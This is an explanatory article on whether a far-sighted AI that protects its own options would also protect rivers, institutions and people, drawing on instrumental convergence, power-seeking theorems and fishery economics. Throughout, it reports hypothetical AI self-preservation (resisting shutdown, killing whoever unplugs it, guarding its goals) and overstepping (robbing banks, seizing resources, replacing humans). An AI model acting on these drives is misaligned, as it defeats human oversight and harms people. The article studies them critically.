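# Whether a Far-Sighted Agent That Protects Its Own Options Also Protects What Humans Value

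## The question and the argument behind it

An agent that plans far ahead has reason to look after whatever it will need later. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that a sufficiently far-sighted machine would spare ecosystems, human institutions and people because it would need them, even if its designers had not made it care about them. Others start from nearly the same account of how goal-directed machines behave and conclude that it would not spare them. Resource economists have long studied the related question of when the owner of a forest or a fishery profits more from conserving it than from selling it off.

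Suppose a machine runs a group of factories on a river bank, and its owners have given it a single task, to make as many pumps as it can for as long as it can. It cools its furnaces with river water. People in a town downstream drink from the river, eat its trout and send technicians to the factories every morning. The machine has a clear reason to keep cold water flowing past its intake pipe, since the furnaces stop without it. It also has a reason to keep the technicians alive and willing to work, but only until it can build something that does their work for less. It has no such reason to protect the trout, because hot, dirty water released below the intake doesn't harm the furnaces, even if it harms the fish.

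### The basic terms

The machine's *objective* is what it is trying to maximise, here the number of pumps. An agent values a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only as a means. The machine's final goal is to make pumps, and cold water is an instrumental goal. A *maximiser* picks whichever available plan scores highest on its objective, and it has no built-in point at which it has done enough. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes an agent whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

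The machine's *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future rewards count in its choices. A pump made t years from now counts as γ^t pumps made today. With γ = 0.5, a pump made in ten years counts for about a thousandth of one made today; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about nine tenths. An agent is *far-sighted* if its discount factor is close to 1.

The difference can decide whether the river stays clean. If the machine dumped slag just above its own intake, it would free enough effort for 5,000 extra pumps this year, but silt in the pipe would make it lose 1,000 pumps in every later year. The weighted loss is 1,000 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 1,000 × γ/(1 − γ). The machine dumps the slag at γ = 0.5, where the loss is 1,000 pumps, but not at γ = 0.9, where it is 9,000. The choice changes at γ = 5/6. The calculation counts only pumps, so it would be the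 same even if the slag also killed every trout in the river.

An *option* is an outcome that an agent can still bring about from its current state. If the machine silted up the pipe, it would lose the option of running its furnaces at full heat next year. A *third-party good* is a feature of the world that someone other than the agent values and that the agent's objective does not include, such as the trout that the townspeople value. A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes and that its objective neither rewards nor penalises, such as the loss of the trout if the machine kills them in the course of making pumps. The same thing can be both useful to the machine and a third-party good, as the river water is. The hope that far-sighted agents will be safe to live near rests on such overlaps.

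### Instrumental convergence

One reason to expect a pump-maker, or any other machine, to protect itself and its supplies comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In it, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only objective is to win chess games. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that the robot would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that if someone keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has reason to kill that person, since nothing in its objective counts against murder. It can also use money and computing power, so it has reason to rob banks and break into computers.

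Bostrom restated the idea as the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental ones, because achieving these makes success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed five such instrumental goals. An agent has reason to preserve itself, because if it still exists in the future, it can work on its goal then. It also has reason to resist changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to serve them later if it still has them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival, particularly for software that can copy itself or switch bodies. The other three are cognitive enhancement, which improves the agent's decisions; better technology, which gets more out of the same inputs; and resource acquisition, since matter, energy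 and time are useful in almost any project.

He attached conditions to most of these. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after its rivals have divided up the resources may find nothing left to take. A very high discount rate (a γ far below 1) would discourage investment in technology. But discounting need not ever make an agent stop finding expansion worthwhile, because it shrinks the present cost of launching a space probe by the same factor as the present value of what that probe might gather in the remote future.

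*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the convergence argument and adds that people may deliberately give an AI a self-preservation goal, some because they would be happy to see it replace humanity and others because they would like something more human-like to talk to.

The thesis concerns agents that at least roughly maximise something, and a recent objection challenges that starting point. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that convergence scenarios assume a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals. It contrasts this optimiser with evolved agents such as humans, which have no single utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and with large language models, which take most of their values from the people who wrote the texts they learned from. If that is right, predictions about maximisers may be a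 poor guide to the machines people actually build. But the objection would not support the hope that far-sighted self-interest will protect the river, because that hope also assumes an agent that works out what its goal requires.

Bostrom's list of five goals does not include protecting rivers, parliaments or people. Whether an agent has reason to protect them depends on how they affect those five goals, which they can hinder as well as help. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

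### The protection argument

Getting from an agent's interest in its own future to the safety of the town takes several steps. Different writers supply different ones and often leave the rest unstated. Set out in full, the *protection argument* has four premises:

1. A far-sighted agent protects whatever its future success depends on.
2. Its success depends on the environment, institutions and people around it.
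3. It will go on depending on them, because no substitute is cheaper and they are worth more intact than used up.
4. What it protects for its own use is near enough what humans value.

Therefore, a far-sighted agent will protect what humans value.

Premise 1 is similar to instrumental convergence but broader. Omohundro and Bostrom write mainly about an agent's own survival, goals, abilities and resources. Premise 1 extends their reasoning to anything outside the agent that these depend on. The slag example shows why this is plausible for an agent with a high γ.

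In premise 2, an agent *depends* on something if the agent would achieve less of its objective without it. The pump-maker depends in this sense on the river, the technicians, and the courts and banks that let it buy steel. Premise 2 is hard to deny for a machine that works inside a human economy.

Premise 3 extends that description to the future, and it can fail in two ways. First, the agent may find a *substitute*, something else that serves its objective as well as the thing it replaces. If a sealed cooling system comes to use fewer resources than the river does, the machine no longer has a reason to keep the river. Second, the agent may have no substitute for a thing and still gain more by consuming it than by keeping it, as when the trees that hold the river bank together are worth more as fuel this winter than as a defence against later floods. Far-sightedness does not guarantee that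 the premise holds. Omohundro observes that an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits for the rest of its existence, so the more an agent values the distant future, the more it stands to gain from a large investment that frees it from the river.

Premise 4 concerns what exactly the machine protects, whereas the earlier question was how long it protects it. For example, the machine might keep water cold enough to cool a furnace but too dirty for trout, or keep a workforce fit and punctual but without a vote.

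All four premises have to be true of the same thing at the same time. The technicians satisfy premise 2 today but will stop satisfying premise 3 once a cheaper robot arrives. The river might keep satisfying premise 3 for centuries while premise 4 fails for everything living in it.

### Who defends it and who denies it

James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help regulate the Earth's climate (the Gaia hypothesis), based a version of the argument on temperature. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), he predicted that hyperintelligent machines would keep the peace with humans because they would need the organic world to keep the planet cool. He told an interviewer in Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that the machines would join in that work "in their own interests". He expected this need to hold "initially at least", but thought the machines would eventually remake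 the planet to suit synthetic life, according to Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*. So he thought premise 3 would hold only for a while.

An online essay, *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, comes closest to stating the full argument. Its author imagines an AI whose only aim is to learn and grow, notes that it would rely on people for electricity, components, information and feedback, and infers that it would step in to prevent nuclear proliferation and dangerous virus research. The author compares this with livestock farming, in which humans bred cattle, pigs and chickens instead of hunting them to extinction. A commenter replied by pointing to battery hens and to male chicks thrown into a grinder at birth. This is a very strong objection to premise 4, because farmers do keep chickens in existence, but for their own use.

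Other defenders argue from what people and the biosphere could teach a machine. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay that its author labels speculative, proposes that a mind improves by finding patterns in real complexity, that such complexity is scarce, and that humanity is an especially rich source of it. *Epistle to the successor*, written as an address to a future AI, appeals to options directly. It argues that the AI should expect to know far more later and may then discover reasons to want advanced biological life, while restoring an ecosystem after destroying it would probably take a great many resources. The author concedes that keeping the biosphere also takes resources, and claims only that it *might* take fewer. The economists' term "option value" fits this argument well, but a reason to keep a sample or a record of life is weaker than a reason to keep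 everyone alive. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall reach a similar conclusion by arguing from the gains from cooperation and trade.

Omohundro and Bostrom, the two founders of the convergence thesis, are among those who deny that it is reassuring in this way. Omohundro expects the net effect of the drives to be "quite negative" unless designers add prosocial terms to the objective, and he also wants laws and enforcement. Bostrom grants that people might arrange matters so that promoting human welfare is an agent's best way to achieve its goal, but he worries that circumstances could change. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would turn on humanity at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it.

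Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focus on premise 3. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's website, they predict that a superintelligent machine would use human helpers at first and then build supply chains and factories that it fully controls, partly because humans could switch it off or create rivals to it. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they add that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and they point to chess, where a human paired with a machine now plays worse than the machine alone. Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had earlier drawn a similarly pessimistic conclusion from a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

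Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to *indifference*. In this debate, an agent is indifferent to some part of the world if its objective takes the same value whatever happens there. It may still be very interested in that part of the world as a means. The pump-maker is indifferent to the river even while it guards its intake, because its objective counts only pumps. Even a small gain can lead such an agent to destroy something it is indifferent to. In a discussion of the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow a fast-growing machine economy by about a month, rather than a year, with a minuscule loss of resources. A maximiser that gains nothing from keeping the Earth habitable has no reason to accept even that delay.

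Some of the disagreement is about timing. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* estimated that going from a working prototype of a fully capable humanoid robot to the 100 million or billion cheap, repairable robots that could replace human labour would take 10 to 20 years. Someone who accepts that estimate can believe that AI systems will need people for decades and still think premise 3 is false in the long run.

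### Valuing things for their own sake

The protection argument is easy to confuse with the hope that an AI might care about nature or people for their own sake. To tell the two apart in the river case, suppose someone gives the machine a free, perfect cooling system. If it then lets the river become polluted, it valued the river only as a coolant.

An agent that went on protecting the river would need a final goal that covers rivers, and foresight does not supply final goals. Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. If so, a machine could become a far better planner without coming to care about the river. Bostrom notes that designers might still deliberately build a machine that does care, though he suspects that one devoted to calculating the digits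 of pi would be technically easier to build.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a machine's desire to conserve would be enough to protect what humans value. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they point out that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out with little notice, and that many would gladly re-engineer the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. A machine with a similar taste for preservation might keep humans but remove their loneliness or their music. This worry is about a machine's final values. The protection argument neither raises nor resolves it, because that argument was meant to work even for a machine that doesn't value preservation for its own sake.

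Trade is also different from dependence. The forum post *Wanted: the AIs will need humans arguments* separates claims of the form "They Will Need Us" from the claim that machines would do better to trade with people than to destroy them. The pump-maker might be able to manage without the town and still find it cheaper to buy the town's labour than to do the work itself.

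## What keeping options open means, and for whom

The slag example supports premise 1, that a far-sighted agent protects whatever its future success depends on, but only for one machine with one known objective. Defenders of the argument usually expect foresight to make an agent careful in general, because an agent that can't be sure what it will need later keeps its options open. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, have expressed this idea mathematically.

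### A measure of options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity that they call POWER. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the action determines how likely each state is to come next. A reward function R gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The POWER of a state s is

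POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in s would collect if it made the best possible choices for the reward function R.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. The definition subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- The average runs over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.
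- (1 − γ)/γ keeps the numbers on one scale. A reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor turns that sum back into 1.

A state therefore has high POWER if an agent there could do well at many different objectives.

Suppose a machine can move once, to any of k sites, and must then stay there. We don't know its objective yet, so we model the yearly reward at each site as an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The machine will pick the site with the largest reward, M, and collect M every year. V*(s, γ) − R(s) is therefore M × γ/(1 − γ), which the scaling factor (1 − γ)/γ reduces to M. POWER is the average of M, which is k/(k + 1), so it is 0.5 with one site, 0.667 with two, 0.75 with three and 0.909 with ten.

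The discount factor does not affect POWER in this example because every site is equally near and equally permanent. Each extra site adds less POWER than the one before it. Going from one site to two raises POWER by 0.167, while going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.008. An agent with plenty of options therefore loses very little POWER when one disappears.

The discount factor also matters when some options don't last. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can stay in one state indefinitely but must return there after every visit to a second state. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from about 0.667 for a very short-sighted agent to about 0.583 for a very far-sighted one, because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the steps it must take to go back.

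### What most objectives favour

We can't infer what a particular agent will do from a high average, so Turner and colleagues also count objectives. They take a reward function and swap its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say an action "tends" to be optimal if at least as many of these rearrangements make it strictly better than the alternative as make it strictly worse.

Suppose an agent can turn left and reach end state A in one step, or turn right and reach a junction in one step, then go on to end state B or C in another. The junction gives no reward, and the end states give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step in some order. With γ = 0.9, the agent turns right in four of the six possible orders, because the reward of 3 is on the right in those four. With γ = 0.5, the extra step halves the value of B and C, and the agent turns right in only two. Below γ = 1/3, it always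 turns left. In this example, foresight has the effect that premise 1 requires, because a higher γ leads the agent to take the longer route with more options in more cases.

The paper contains general theorems of this kind. One applies at every discount factor, but only if the futures open to the agent after one action include an exact copy, with the states relabelled, of the futures open after the other. The left-or-right example doesn't qualify, because the routes differ in length. Another theorem requires less of the environment but covers only agents that maximise average reward per step, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. When one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, these agents tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour keeping the character alive,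 even though few resemble the game's normal score.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result beyond perfectly optimal agents to many other decision procedures whose settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. It also shows that at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown in a toy environment, up from the earlier paper's bound of at least half.

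The theorems have limits, most of which Turner and colleagues state themselves. They assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely. They count every rearrangement equally, though designers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others. The theorem about average reward concerns where agents end up, not how they get there, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room may still cross it. The paper also includes an environment in which moving to a high-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions, because a few reward functions that yield extremely high value there raise the average.

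All these options belong to the agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents, those with γ close to 1, tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They have not proved this, and their model contains only one agent, though later work has extended POWER to two agents.

### Foresight in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for agents moving around small grids, with a random reward between 0 and 1 on each cell. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. An agent in the centre can reach any cell within two steps, while an agent in one corner needs four to reach the opposite corner.

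He then varied the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99 in a maze. A short-sighted agent considers little beyond the next step, so its POWER was high and about equal at every junction, low and about equal at every dead end, and in between in corridors. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same immediate moves. From the first, the agent may need at least ten steps to reach its best cell, while from the second it never needs more than seven. Only a far-sighted agent has much reason to prefer the second. He found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

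In these grids, a longer horizon narrowed the set of places that were most useful to be in, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that foresight will make an agent careful about everything. Harris measured which positions were best for an agent, not what it would give up to keep a particular cell intact. But the two are related, because closing the central junction would cut the agent off from much of the maze, while closing a dead end would remove only one possible goal. If a river's water supply is like the junction and its trout are like the dead end, an agent could guard the water closely and lose almost nothing if the trout died out.

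### The case for leaving things unbroken

The same theorems provide the best formal support for the protection argument. Turner and colleagues describe a robot moving through a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so they suggest that optimal agents tend not to do so.

The point generalises if a state describes the world completely, down to each vase and each fish, and if objectives range over complete states. Breaking something that nobody can repair then makes every state in which it is whole unreachable. Ten fragile objects can be whole or broken in 1,024 combinations, and after one breaks, only 512 of these are still reachable. Suppose each combination has its own random reward and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. If the agent leaves a vase alone today, it can still break it tomorrow, so waiting is never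 worse. Breaking the vase today is a permanent mistake under half of all objectives.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a similar result by a different method. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Since we know nothing about her desires, he treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. In one example, Sia is offered a new prize every day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will very probably wait. More generally, he finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that lead to more choices later.

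A defender of the protection argument could apply this to the living world. A machine that let a river die could no longer reach any future that contained the river's fish, and under most possible objectives it would have reason not to rush into that loss. *Epistle to the successor* makes the same appeal in ordinary language, asking a future AI to keep the biosphere in case the AI later finds reasons to want it.

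### One objective instead of the average

The argument gives the agent a reason to delay, but the delay eventually ends. In the room with ten fragile objects, each of the 1,024 combinations of broken and whole objects is equally likely to have the highest reward, and only one combination has all ten whole. So only one objective in 1,024 would lead the agent to leave everything intact for good, and on average it would end up breaking five objects. Sia likewise waits until her favourite prize comes round and then takes it.

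Harris describes the same pattern in a reply to a reader's question about a machine devoted to making paperclips. He expects such a machine to first accumulate POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware, which would be just as useful for making thumbtacks or pencils. Later it would use up that POWER making paperclips, and each step would leave it less able to do anything else, until its POWER was zero. He calls the story hypothetical and suggests testing it by tracking an agent's POWER as it moves towards its goal. Similarly, a family saving for a house keeps its financial options open for years, then gives most of them up when it buys one.

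Waiting also loses much of its value once an agent knows what it wants. Harris introduces POWER by asking the reader to imagine being an agent that does not yet know what its goal will be. It makes sense for such an agent to keep the vase. A pump-maker, however, already knows that it wants pumps. It may not know which materials it will need in fifty years, so it has a real reason to keep things that might prove useful. But that reason applies only to things that might help it make pumps, and the trout are unlikely to be among them.

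In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) applies this objection to the theorems themselves. He describes an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. The agent shuts itself down because it acts on its own values, even though most ways of rearranging those numbers would make it avoid shutdown. Facts about the rearrangements could still matter to an outsider who doesn't know which values training will produce. Thorstad doubts that they help much even then, because designers and training make some values far more likely than others. As an example, he says it is not mere luck that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her.

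If we cannot conclude from the rearrangements that an actual machine would resist shutdown, we also cannot conclude that it would spare a vase.

An even more serious problem for the protection argument is its assumption that objectives range over complete states. When every complete state gets its own random reward, a room with a whole vase almost certainly gets a different reward from the same room with a broken one. Nearly every objective therefore favors one or the other by assumption, and half of them favor the broken vase. Objectives that people write down are usually much narrower. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects".

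Under the formula k/(k + 1), an agent's POWER depends on which features of the world can affect its reward. Suppose a pump-maker can settle permanently into any of three levels of production, with the trout either alive or dead, which makes six end states. If the reward ranges over complete states, the machine's POWER is 6/7, or 0.857, while the trout are alive. Once they are dead, only three end states remain and its POWER drops to 0.75. If the reward depends only on the level of production, the six end states carry just three different rewards, so its POWER is 0.75 whether the trout are alive or dead.

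Rearranging rewards does not avoid this problem. If we take an objective that counts only pumps and shuffle its rewards among the six states, most of the resulting objectives are no longer about pumps. One might give the highest reward to middling production with dead trout and the lowest to middling production with live trout. "Most objectives", in the theorems, therefore includes many that nobody would give to a machine.

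The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad illustrates this with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent does things like counting sheep there and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. He thinks a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and would treat them as it treated shutdown. But anyone who says so has given up counting states as a guide to behaviour. Vases and trout raise the same problem. Pollution destroys an enormous number of options if the modeller lists a river's fish species one by one, but it may destroy none if the modeller lists only the water temperature.

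### The coin and the vase

A calculation separates the effect of patience from the effect of caring. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. It can reach the coin in 4 steps by knocking over a vase, or in 6 steps by going around it. With a discount factor of γ, the coin is worth γ^4 by the short route and γ^6 by the long one.

| Discount factor | Short route, vase broken | Long route, vase whole | Cost of the detour |
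|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.125 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.941 | 0.019 |

The more patient agent would lose much less by going around the vase, about 2 per cent of the coin's value compared with 19 per cent for the less patient agent. It still breaks the vase, because it maximises its score and the short route scores higher at any γ below 1. At γ = 1 the routes tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that spares the vase.

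A more patient agent does need less incentive to spare the vase. Suppose its objective also gave some weight to keeping the vase whole. At γ = 0.9, the agent would take the long route only if an intact vase were worth more than an eighth of a coin, discounted to the present. At γ = 0.99, a fiftieth of a coin would be enough. Designers can exploit this by adding auxiliary rewards that penalise an agent for losing the ability to pursue other goals, though the agent's reason to take the long route then comes from those added rewards.

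Patience also makes an agent more willing to accept a delay to satisfy a destructive preference. Suppose the vase were on the long route instead of the short one, and the agent valued smashing it at a twentieth of a coin. The agent would take the short route at γ = 0.9 and the long one at γ = 0.99.

Foresight's power to make care a smaller sacrifice also depends on the agent having only one coin to fetch. If a new coin appears each time it collects one, and the vase stays in the way, avoiding the vase adds two steps to every trip. Over endless trips, an agent with γ = 0.9 would collect coins worth 1.91 by the short route and 1.13 by the long one. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 24.4 and 16.1. The more patient agent loses a slightly smaller share of its total, 34 per cent instead of 41, but its loss in coins is more than ten times as large. The share lost never falls below a third, however patient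 the agent is. A pump-maker meant to run for centuries is more like this agent than one on a single errand. If sparing the trout slows production a little every day, foresight does not make the loss negligible.

### How much convergence proves

Premise 1 generalises from instrumental convergence, so doubts about convergence also apply to it. Gallow tested Bostrom's list of shared instrumental goals and found that an agent with random desires is only somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires, and to keep more choices open. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence.

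He is careful not to overstate these effects. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either. A bias towards future choices can also favour a risky option over a safe one. In one of his cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Since roulette leads to more choices, random desires make her more likely to play the first round, despite a one-in-six chance of dying.

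Gallow's most relevant result for third-party goods concerns one-off decisions. If an agent's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. So if it must choose between sparing the trout and killing them, and no later choices depend on the decision, the odds are even. With three available acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, and with four, at least 12.5 per cent. Gallow uses his results to question whether disaster is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. He points out, for instance, that a future without humans might offer an agent fewer choices, because other deliberating agents tend to force decisions on it. That might count in favour of keeping people around, but it is far from enough to predict that the agent will do so.

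Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. He represents an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can choose from, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible final outcomes. If one path offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the path extends the set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Survival and free information roughly fit this pattern. For example, a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

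In most real choices, each path closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second raises the chance of one chosen outcome to one half and leaves the other three at one sixth each. An agent that likes every outcome but one does better with the first power, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it a five in six chance. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second power, which gives it a one in two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. Which power is greater therefore depends on what the agent wants.

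In decisions about third-party goods, usually neither choice keeps open all the futures that the other does. Keeping a river clean preserves futures with trout, while using it as a drain for a larger furnace opens up futures with more pumps. The agent's interest in options doesn't settle such a choice, so its objective has to. Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Many such agents would give up a lot or take large risks to get it. An agent with that power might be able to save the trout as easily as kill them, but the power's appeal doesn't depend on the agent wanting to save them.

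Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predictions of catastrophe need the stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who may exercise judgement, and that they describe agents with little or no moral understanding or motivation.

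As evidence that machines may have such restraints, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. This is thin evidence, since a model's account of what it would do may differ from what an agent built on it does. Turner had already answered the general point in his dissertation, where he writes that a clever machine may know what people want but won't act on that knowledge unless its optimisation is aligned with human values.

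Thorstad's restraints could protect third-party goods even when those goods are useless to the machine, but only if someone has managed to give the machine a final value that covers them.

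## How far dependence and patience protect a resource

Thorstad's restraints would come from values that a machine already holds. A machine without such values will protect the river or the technicians only while it needs them. Premises 2 and 3 are that it does need them and always will.

### Three kinds of dependence

The pump-maker needs its many inputs in three different ways. An input is *necessary* if nothing else could do its work. Energy is the clearest example, since no invention will let a furnace run without it. An input is *replaceable* if something else could do the same work, given enough resources. The river is a replaceable coolant because the machine could build a sealed cooling system, and the technicians are replaceable if robots can learn their jobs. The machine needs other inputs only *for a time*. It can't do without the engineers who help it design those robots, but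 once the design works, it needs neither them nor a substitute.

Premise 2 is true of all these inputs today. Premise 3 can safely be assumed only for energy, and even there it protects less than it seems to. The machine needs some source of energy, but this could be a dam, a coal seam or sunlight, so it has no lasting reason to keep any particular one. Likewise, it will always need cooling but may not always need this river. People mostly value particular things, such as this river and the residents of this town, while the things machines will always need tend to be general, such as energy, materials and a stable place to work.

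An agent may also use up something it needs. The pump-maker digs up iron ore because it needs iron. Living resources, unlike ore, grow back, so their owner can choose between a harvest every year and one large harvest now. Economists have modeled that choice.

### The owner of a wild stock

Fishery economists traditionally blamed overfishing on the lack of an owner, since any fish one crew leaves in a shared sea can be caught by the next. They expected a single owner to be more careful. In *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, Munro and Sumaila (2015) recall a 1962 study of Pacific halibut in which Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a private owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate.

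The mathematician Colin Clark disagreed. His *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) showed that in some circumstances an owner would make the most money by fishing a stock to the brink of extinction. In a companion article in *Science*, quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), he warned that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

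In the simplest version of the model, fish cost nothing to catch and always sell at the same price. The stock grows each year by

growth = r × x × (1 − x/K)

- x is the current size of the stock.
- K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unfished stock levels off.
- r is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock, which has plenty of food and space.

The owner has a yearly discount rate δ, which corresponds to a discount factor γ of 1/(1 + δ). We can think of δ as the interest the owner could earn by selling fish and investing the money. One more tonne of fish left in the water adds r(1 − 2x/K) tonnes to yearly growth. One more tonne sold adds interest worth δ tonnes a year. The owner therefore fishes the stock down until the two are equal, which gives

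best stock = (K/2) × (1 − δ/r)

If δ is as high as r or higher, the owner takes every fish.

Suppose an untouched stock weighs 1,000 tonnes and r is 8 per cent. At δ = 2 per cent, the owner sells 625 tonnes immediately and keeps 375. Interest on the sale is worth 12.5 tonnes a year and the yearly catch is 18.75 tonnes, for a total of 31.25. Selling everything would bring in only 20. At δ = 8 per cent, the owner sells everything, because the interest is then worth 80 tonnes a year, while keeping half the stock would bring in 60, with 40 from interest and 20 from fish.

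As δ approaches 0, the owner keeps 500 tonnes. Even a perfectly patient owner does not keep the other half, because the goal is the largest catch that can continue indefinitely. An untouched stock has no net growth, since births and the growth of individual fish only offset deaths. At half that size, the stock grows by 20 tonnes a year, its maximum. An owner with interests beyond the catch might keep more fish. The philosopher Bryan Norton makes a similar claim about humanity's long-term interests in his convergence hypothesis.

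The slower a resource grows, the more patient its owner must be to preserve it. The pump-maker in the earlier example, with γ = 0.9, would refuse to dump slag above its own intake, but it would sell all these fish if it owned them, because its discount rate is about 11 per cent. Even an owner with γ = 0.99, which looks decades ahead, would wipe out a stock whose r was 1 per cent, because the owner's discount rate is slightly higher than that.

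An expected rise in price can make up for a stock's slow growth. In the lecture notes *Optimal management of renewable resources* (2013), Diekert explains that an owner compares the return on money with the full gain from leaving a fish in the sea, including any rise in its net price. If harvesting costs nothing, an owner who discounts at 10 per cent but expects the price to rise by 4 per cent a year acts like one who discounts at 6 per cent. If the stock's intrinsic growth rate, r, is 8 per cent, that owner keeps an eighth of the natural stock, but would keep none without the expected price rise.

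### When the last fish costs too much

Real fish cost money to catch, and they usually cost more as they become scarce, because boats must search longer for each one. Suppose the cost per tonne is inversely proportional to the size of the stock and equals the selling price when the stock is 0.2K. With r still at 8 per cent, Clark's method gives the following results.

| Discount rate δ | Discount factor γ | Stock kept if harvesting is free | Stock kept if harvesting is costly |
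|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.50K | 0.60K |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.375K | 0.52K |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.25K | 0.46K |
| 8% | 0.93 | 0 | 0.37K |
| 16% | 0.86 | 0 | 0.29K |

Fishing costs protect some fish even from a very impatient owner, who stops at 0.2K because catching any more would lose money. They also give a patient owner a reason to keep more than half the natural stock, since a denser stock is cheaper to fish. Sinn (1982) found that when an earlier economist's model included such costs, even a species with very low growth potential should not die out.

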